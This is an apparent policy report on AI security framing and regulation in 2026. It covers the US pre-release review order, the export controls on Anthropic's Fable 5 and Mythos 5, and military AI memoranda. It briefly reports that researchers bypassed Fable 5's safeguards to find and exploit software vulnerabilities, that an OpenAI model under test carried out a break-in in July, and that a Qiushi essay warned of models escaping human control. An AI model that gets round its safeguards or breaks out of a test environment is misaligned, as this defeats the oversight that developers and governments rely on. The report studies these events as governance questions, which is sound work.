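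The order cites the achievements of American companies as the reason for the new name, and the passages reporters have quoted mention no danger. Officials made the security argument. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described a consensus that leading in AI is "the most important thing for national security", speaking after a White House lunch that day at which technology companies agreed to an accord on developing AI safely. Trump later conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

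Compliance has been uneven. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on State Department and Energy Department pages. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would also keep using it.

The name change did not alter any company's duties, but the order could still cause problems for people who want to limit AI. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, by which he meant systems that nobody can control. Under the federal definition, a ban on "super intelligence" would also cover spam filters. Anyone drafting such a law will have to define the dangerous systems separately, by what they can do.

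### Europe: security outside the Act and inside it

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Article 2). An intelligence service that commissions a face-recognition system for its own use is therefore exempt, but if a police force later uses the same system to look for burglars, the Act covers that use. A company that sells one system for both purposes has to follow the Act, although the intelligence service's use stays exempt.

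The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI has a similar clause. The convention is a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join it. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that the activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence.

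These exclusions fit the third view better than the first, because a government can exempt a system from civilian regulation by calling it a national security tool, while ordinary companies remain bound. But the exclusions are poor evidence that officials securitized AI in particular. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so the EU would probably have excluded it whatever anyone thought of AI. The Commission's original proposal excluded only military systems, and the member states added the national security exclusion during the negotiations.

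Scholars had noticed that governments increasingly provide security by regulating companies instead of acting themselves. In *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) argues that there is also "more security in regulation", meaning that areas once dominated by commercial aims, such as product rules, take on the aims of the security state. For AI, he asked whether its military uses would come to shape the regulation of all its uses, and whether the alliance with the United States would override Europe's wish for its own approach. He considered both questions undecided in 2023.

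The finished Act partly supports his view. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 to help them comply lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control among those risks. American officials would usually call these national security matters, but in the EU a civilian office in Brussels still handles them under a public statute, and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

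In 2026 EU legislators postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The main reasons they gave were that the technical standards were unfinished and that European companies needed relief to compete. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

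The argument for the delay included a fear of falling behind the United States and China, but this was chiefly a fear of economic decline. The EU thus weakened civilian regulation to stay competitive, with little need to claim that anyone's survival was at stake. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and matter more for frontier AI than the rules on job applicants do.

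### China: security review as ordinary procedure

China provides the strongest evidence that security language and regulation are compatible. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The company must also keep its model from producing content that endangers national security or undermines the state. Under a technical standard, the company should test for this with a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking what the model says and at least 500 more that the model should refuse to answer.

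In the network that Guo and Zhang built from Chinese texts, the neighbours of *anquan* include "evaluation", "grading" and "filing", all routine administrative steps. This is consistent with the work of Bigo and the Paris School, which treats security as a product of routine practice. Security is part of the normal form that a company fills in, so officials don't declare an emergency each time they review a chatbot.

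By the three tests set out earlier, the Chinese system is strict but only partly civilian. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which leads it, is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party, and the Ministry of Public Security was among the bodies that issued the measures. The procedure is public, and officials took comments on a draft in April 2023. The measures slow release. The draft would also have covered research and development, but officials narrowed it to avoid holding back the industry.

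Much of this system protects the party's control of information, which has little to do with the dangers of frontier models. A model could answer every political question acceptably and still help someone break into a power station. There are signs of a wider concern. On 3 November 2026, the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. If "the whole life cycle" comes to include training, China would have a control on AI development that neither the EU nor the United States has. But the agency has only announced a plan, and Chinese officials have discussed a general AI law for years without passing one.

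### Comparing language with outcomes

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security in official texts | Dominance as an aim; since 2026, danger from particular models | Mostly health, rights and product safety; national security excluded | Security and stability throughout |
| Main rules on frontier developers | No general federal statute; export controls on particular models in 2026 | Duties on general-purpose models since 2025 | Assessment and filing of public services since 2023 |
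| Latest change to general rules | Reporting duties revoked in 2025 | High-risk duties postponed in 2026 | Faster legislation promised in 2026 |

This evidence shows no simple relation between how much a government talks about security and how strictly it regulates AI. China uses security language most, has binding rules and says it wants more of them. The EU uses it least and has the most detailed statute, though it has just delayed parts of it. The US government removed rules in a text that barely mentioned security, and later imposed restrictions citing security.

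The three cases support what the contrast between Biden and Trump suggested, that security framing alone is not enough to make civilian rules disappear. It seems to matter more what a government says it is securing. Chinese officials restrict what a chatbot may say to protect political order, while American officials have a reason to leave developers alone if they want to protect a technological lead. Three cases can't establish a pattern, however, and China differs from the other two in so many ways that its security language may not explain its rules at all.

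### What survey evidence can add

An experiment could separate the effect of framing from other differences between governments. A researcher would randomly assign people to read about the race with China, the dangers of AI, or neither, and then ask them all whether they support the same rule. Any difference in support between the groups would be due to what they read.

The nearest example is a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Respondents read an article calling for heavy investment to stay ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity or, in the control group, no article. Everyone then rated two statements, one supporting more spending on military AI and the other supporting cooperation with China even if this gave up some of the American advantage.

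People who had read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with spending. In the other groups, including the one that had read the nationalist article, support for the two was about equal, as if people saw no conflict between them. The nationalist message apparently did little to turn people against cooperation, though the views of an audience that already believed in a race had less room to change. The experiment measured views on weapons and diplomacy, and these may not carry over to rules for companies.

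A newer experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), randomized the content of the rules instead. It showed people in seven countries, including the United States and China, pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they favoured innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This design can show which features make a rule popular, but not whether talk of an AI race changes anyone's mind, because everyone read the same balanced introduction.

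Ordinary polls give less clear evidence of how security language affects public support. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight in eight wordings, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was lowest, at 59%, for "national-security testing" of the most capable models, while 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Among Republicans, 65% supported the security version and 72% the safety version; among Democrats, 56% supported the security version and 72% the safety version.

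If that gap is real, advocates who relabel safety tests as security tests to win over conservatives may lose support in both parties. But the institute did not randomly assign the two labels to otherwise identical proposals, so some of the gap may come from differences in who would run the tests or whether companies would have to take part. The institute also recruited people from opt-in web panels.

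Other pollsters asked voters directly about the trade-off with China. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result, although Republicans were less keen. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar result, but a coalition of artists and musicians paid for that poll, so it calls for some caution. Gallup, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, found that Americans want both progress in AI and safety rules. The Project is a think tank that grew out of the national security commission and has no obvious interest in playing down the race.

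In the RAND survey, Sargent and colleagues asked respondents whom they would trust most to run very capable AI systems, and used a regression to see which attitudes went with which answer. With each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance on the ten-point scale, the odds of choosing the US government, relative to choosing none of the options, rose by about 14%, and the odds of choosing private firms rose by about 11%. Concern about Chinese dominance had no association with the answer that no oversight is necessary.

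These are correlations, and the question was about managing AI systems as well as overseeing them. Still, they fit the third view better than the first. Among ordinary Americans, fear of China is associated with somewhat more trust in the national government and has no visible link to wanting no oversight. So if officials who cite China remove rules, public demand is unlikely to be the reason.

### Ideology and lobbying as rival explanations

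Even if the studies had found a correlation between security language and weak rules, it would not have shown that the language caused the weak rules. Officials may choose a policy first and the language to justify it later, or something else, such as a president's general dislike of regulation, may lead to both.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider ideology as an explanation. Most of the threat-based documents in their collection date from Trump's first term, and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive because they had few presidential texts to compare, and Trump's December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI doesn't fit the pattern. But ideology explains the 2025 deregulation better than security does, given the free-market reasons in the January order and Lutnick's complaint.

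Lobbying explains some things that ideology can't. Abiri notes that AI companies thoroughly adopted security language in their comments on the AI Action Plan, and quotes a claim from a Senate hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". According to Transformer, some people who make the security argument sincerely believe it, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or a return on their investments. The European delay suggests that companies can get regulatory relief without that argument, since Airbus and Mistral were heard in Brussels without having to describe a threat to anyone's survival. Lobbyists use security arguments when they are available, but appeals to competitiveness seem to work nearly as well.

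Neither explanation easily accounts for the American government's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The same administration had revoked the reporting duties imposed under Biden in January 2025. The president, his party's views on regulation and the industry's interest in avoiding it had not changed since then, but the models had, and officials now believed that one of the two could produce a usable cyberweapon.

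## Export controls and pre-release review of frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was a breakthrough in cybersecurity and that hackers could misuse it. The Center for American Progress traces the government's later measures to that announcement. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the administration opposed wider civilian access to the model while the National Security Agency continued to use it.

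### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised order on 2 June. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the reduction to 30 days a minor win for the industry, but thought Sacks had "lost the war" because the rest of the order was practically the same.

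The result was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for a review in four steps:

1. Security officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that passes a threshold on it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
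4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, with a preference for those that can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order describes this framework as voluntary, and section 3(c) states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. The president gave up little with this disclaimer. As Just Security points out, he could not lawfully have required permits without relying on a statute, and the order invokes none. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a mistaken classification.

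The 30-day limit covers only the time before the first trusted partners receive a model. The order sets no limit on how long the developer must then wait before a public release. The threshold for a covered frontier model concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

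On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The letter did not bar American customers, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) suggests that the complete shutdown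 may also have served a political purpose.

The shutdown interrupted some safety work on the danger that the restriction was meant to reduce. The Next Web reports that the British government's AI Security Institute had been evaluating the models when it lost access to them.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restriction in a second letter on 26 June. The letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to government-approved users, while the public still had no access to the more heavily protected Fable 5.

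Lutnick rescinded the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Even after the legal restriction ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

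Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the reported way around the model's safeguards in more than 99% of cases, but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. It described these promises as part of a partnership that predated the dispute, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them was a condition for lifting the controls.

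### OpenAI's staged release and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to give everyone access that day but limited the release at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

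OpenAI's delay is better evidence of de facto licensing than the action against Anthropic, which was legally bound to obey the order it received. OpenAI described only a request, and the framework for handling such requests did not yet exist, but it still held back a finished model until the government agreed to a wider release. Altman's explanation meets the earlier standard for attributing a delay to the government because he gave both the original plan and the reason for changing it.

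The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but Altman didn't give that reason. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern or valued its goodwill as a customer. The company called the limited preview a "short-term step" and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

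The order had given officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design that process. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the framework in Washington the next day. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that people familiar with the meeting called it a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

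The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. One was whether a company that shares a model with the American government may also share it with a foreign government. The answer would matter to the British institute that lost access in June.

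On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

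Since October, the clearest new limit on a frontier developer has been self-imposed rather than required by civilian regulation. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. He could extend the delay if security and safety were not good enough by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

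### Which agencies decide

Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

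| Task in the order | Who is responsible | Role of civilian standards staff |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA, and CISA for Homeland Security | The Commerce Department consults through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Decide which models to cover | The director of the NSA | The order names none |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer with the federal government | The order names none |

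NIST, the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards for industry, therefore advises on the design but has no guaranteed part in the decision on a particular model. BGR also noticed that under the May draft, the agencies in charge would have consulted NIST's director directly, whereas under the signed order they go through the commerce secretary, a political appointee.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no independent expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These checks would lengthen the review, though the centres it names already have secure facilities and technical staff.

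The formal arrangement does not explain the June letter, because the framework was unfinished and Lutnick used a different power. A civilian department made the decision, but it was exercising a national security power under the president. Kessler confirmed in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global.

The deciding body is less certain for GPT-5.6. OpenAI referred only to the government, and no published document identifies which officials made and ended the request. OpenAI formally made the decision, since it could have refused, but in practice it waited for the executive branch to answer.

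### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the information to officials, according to Reddie. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

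Anthropic called the finding narrow and said it showed no ability unique to Mythos. The company tested several other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep the demonstrated ability from attackers, who could have used another model.

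The government's best reply is that the danger went beyond what the demonstration showed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who saw part of the barrier fail might reasonably have feared that someone would soon find a larger gap. This reasoning supports a short suspension while testers investigate, but it supports eighteen days of export controls only if the investigation needed that long or found something worse, and the government has published no such finding.

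Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for testing AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The letter could still be right, since strong safeguards can have weaknesses, but Anthropic's account makes the lack of a published reason more awkward. When members of Congress asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

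The two sides also describe the warning differently. Sacks says Anthropic refused an earlier request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, which implies that export law was a last resort. Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the letter gave no details and that officials had so far supplied only spoken evidence. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for changes without fully explaining their evidence.

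Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process with a technical basis. It also warned that a standard under which a narrow flaw was enough to recall a model would halt almost every new release in the industry. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the warning has some merit. Anthropic says that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, so a rule that tolerates no bypass would amount to a ban.

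Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which was already in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this, because it shows that the administration was also worried about another company's model. But the government has not explained why it sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic a binding order after launch.

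### Congress asks for the criteria

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), came from Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu. They asked:

- what evidence the department had of a risk involving foreign military intelligence
- whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same ability, and whether officials had tested them to the same standard
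- when officials first told the developer about their concern, and whether it had a chance to respond
- who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria
- whether the department planned to send similar letters to other developers

A published rule or court record would normally contain these details. The four members offered to receive a classified briefing, so secrecy alone did not justify leaving them uninformed. They set a deadline of 26 June, and Lutnick eased the controls that day without publishing any criteria.

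At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases and pointed to the June order as the framework for now. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly came through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler responded with his remark about the tools at the bureau's disposal.

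Some senators later asked about the unpublished framework as well. Members of Congress could question the executive through letters and hearings, but they could not lift a restriction that way.

### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's letter cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations as well as section 4817, on emerging technology. Section 744.22(b) lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

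That provision fits the letter badly because it is meant to stop particular users in particular countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. These included people with no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence, such as a Canadian programmer at a legal software company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, acknowledges that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear. But it found no precedent for using that fear to impose a worldwide requirement regardless of purpose.

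The letter also left unclear what the department was controlling. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. Earlier rules had covered model weights, but Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the department has treated a model itself as controlled technology.

The letter covered "sending or taking" the model out of the United States and releasing it to a foreign national, even on American soil. Shipping the weights abroad is plainly an export. An Anthropic engineer from another country who works directly with the weights probably receives controlled technology. The dispute is over ordinary customers, who send questions and read the answers.

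The department's past advisory opinions support the customer's position. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

The department could answer that letting rivals use a model gives them its technology over time, because customers can extract much of a model's knowledge through distillation. In this technique, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

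A counterargument in the Harvard Law Review is that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. It draws on the export rules for software, under which showing a foreign national source code, the instructions programmers write, can count as an export. The rules exclude object code, the version a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules, though distillation may prove much easier than reconstructing source code.

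Distillation also does not match the government's stated worry that people would use Fable 5 to attack computers, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. An argument about copying might bring the model under export law, but it would not explain why a flaw in the safeguards made a licence necessary on 12 June and a better filter made it unnecessary on 30 June.

Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that a particular answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed for an item that export law already restricts. This theory fits the danger better, and it avoids the argument about release because the user undoubtedly receives the answer. However, the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models and did not mention individual answers. A control on dangerous answers would also have left most uses of Fable 5 unrestricted.

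Harvard Law Review suggests another possible defence, since the export regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. This defence would be hard to reconcile with the claim that customers never receive the model, although lawyers can argue both in the alternative. It is also unclear whether sanctions law would have helped the government, because it covers some cloud services but has its own protection for informational materials.

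On these arguments, the letter was probably within export law as applied to weights sent abroad or handled by foreign staff, but this affected relatively few people. Its application to ordinary customers, who were the ones who lost access, was doubtful. A court could not overturn the letter on that ground alone, because the 2018 act rules out ordinary judicial review.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is an American company based in San Jose, but some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion is well placed to challenge the government because the government's letter itself barred those employees. A purely American customer might have had to blame its loss of access on Anthropic's decision to shut off everyone.

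The case is *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Legion said it would seek an order blocking enforcement while the case proceeded. It argued that competitive ground lost during a suspension could never be regained. Anthropic did not join the suit and said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

Lutnick removed the controls a week after Legion filed. No ruling has been reported as of early December 2026. If the case continues, the government can argue that it is moot because there is no longer an order for the court to block. Legion could respond that the department might send another letter and withdraw it before a judge could decide. Courts sometimes hear cases on that ground, but Legion would have to show that the same thing was reasonably likely to happen to it again.

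The main legal question is therefore unanswered, and the department can still use its broad reading of export law against the next developer.

### How long the releases slipped

The dates allow a fairly exact count of how long each model was unavailable or restricted.

| Model | How the government intervened | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Private letter requiring an export licence | Withdrawn 12 June | All users regained access 1 July | 19 days |
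| Mythos 5 | The same letter | Withdrawn 12 June | Approved US organisations regained access 26 June | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Request to hold back a general launch | Limited preview 26 June | General release 9 July | 13 days |

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn. The controls on it lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the day after they ended. Some partners not on the 26 June list waited more than 14 days for Mythos 5. The selected partners could use GPT-5.6 throughout its 13 days of limited access.

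Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. This does not show that early access delayed the model's release, because officials can test a model while the company prepares to launch it.

By the three tests, the executive made the decision, it acted through private communications, and release slowed for about two or three weeks. The new filter on Fable 5 stayed in place after the export controls ended. Anthropic sends requests that the filter blocks to an older model, so some programmers with legitimate work still received less capable help after 1 July.

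### Whether training or internal use slowed

The June order does not limit training, and the Commerce letter did not require Anthropic to stop it. The letter restricted some internal use because it covered foreign employees. From 12 to 26 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let them use Mythos 5, and the second letter left the same restriction on Fable 5 in place. American employees could continue to use both models.

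Anthropic's limit on internal use may have slowed its research, especially if foreign staff held important posts, but the company has reported no postponed training run as a result, and it trained a new filter during the same period. OpenAI's limited preview applied to outside customers, and Altman mentioned no restriction on the company's own researchers. The evidence shows delayed releases and a brief, partial limit on internal use at one company, but no sign that training stopped.

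Anthropic later chose to delay its own pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei attributes the decision to a higher standard of security and alignment and denies that any incident prompted it. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

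A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is small largely because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the postponed run with better methods.

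On that estimate, each day of postponed pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by about an hour or two. If a day of delayed release had the same effect, which is a generous assumption, the 19 days without Fable 5 would have delayed them by roughly one day. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic could go on training and using its models. For the same reason, the episode gives little support to the fear that a short release review would make the United States lose its technical lead, though it can reduce a company's sales.

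Limits on developers' internal use of their models could matter more. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will test a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees also lasted 14 days for Mythos 5, but it applied only once and to only part of the staff.

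Amodei wants the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. The June measures did not create that power. They would have been little help with the July break-in by an OpenAI model that was being tested.

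## Military demand and the companies that set limits

In March 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a security risk. The department, an Anthropic customer, objected that the company would not let the military use its model Claude for everything the law allowed. Three months later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models for almost the opposite reason, that they were dangerous.

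Some critics fear that military demand weakens restraint. In their account, the armed forces buy a frontier model, build it into their work and come to depend on it. Any use the supplier forbids then looks like a way for an outsider to stop an operation. Officials use security powers to remove the limit or the supplier, and other companies drop their own limits to avoid the same treatment. This could happen even if nobody believed that safety rules slow development or that China is close behind. But a large customer can also strengthen restraint by insisting on more testing than civilian buyers ask for.

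### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, President Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but set conditions on its use. The memorandum applied mainly to the government rather than private companies, according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic conditions, unless a senior official waived the requirement in writing.

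President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, three days after his order on pre-release review. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A public list | No list; a general rule against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful or unauthorized surveillance |
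| Testing | Risk assessment and realistic tests for high-impact uses | "Rigorous" tests of security and function; agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods |
| Human control of weapons | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions; a Pentagon directive covers other weapons | The Pentagon must update that directive within 90 days; commanders remain accountable |
| Speed | Faster adoption, subject to the framework | The most advanced models "without delay" |
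| Suppliers | Voluntary government testing of new models | No company may be able to block, disable or degrade a system |

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governance first to adoption first. That is a fair description of the emphasis, although NSM-25 also called for speed and NSPM-11 still requires testing. The clearest loss is the list of prohibited uses. A rule against unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the old ban on inferring people's politics from biometric data covered conduct that might be legal. NSPM-11 also called for a new governance policy and a classified annex. Either could restore some of the old prohibitions, but the public can't check whether the annex does.

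The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the department last revised it in 2023 and that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but the Department of Defense's summary says they must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warns that the next update could radically change the American approach. It could also make the rule more precise, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends.

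NSPM-11 also tells national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The instruction extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

The memorandum doesn't define a pattern of conduct, so it is unclear whether a limit on use would count. The policy on suppliers concerns a company's capability to prevent use, and a contract term doesn't enable anyone to switch the system off. But an official could argue that a supplier has enough power to prevent use if it can sue or withdraw its service over a breach. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would drop the term.

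### The dispute with Anthropic

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, OpenAI and xAI also won awards.

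Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for the military. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or technically block a use. The department gave the company a top-secret clearance while the limits were in force.

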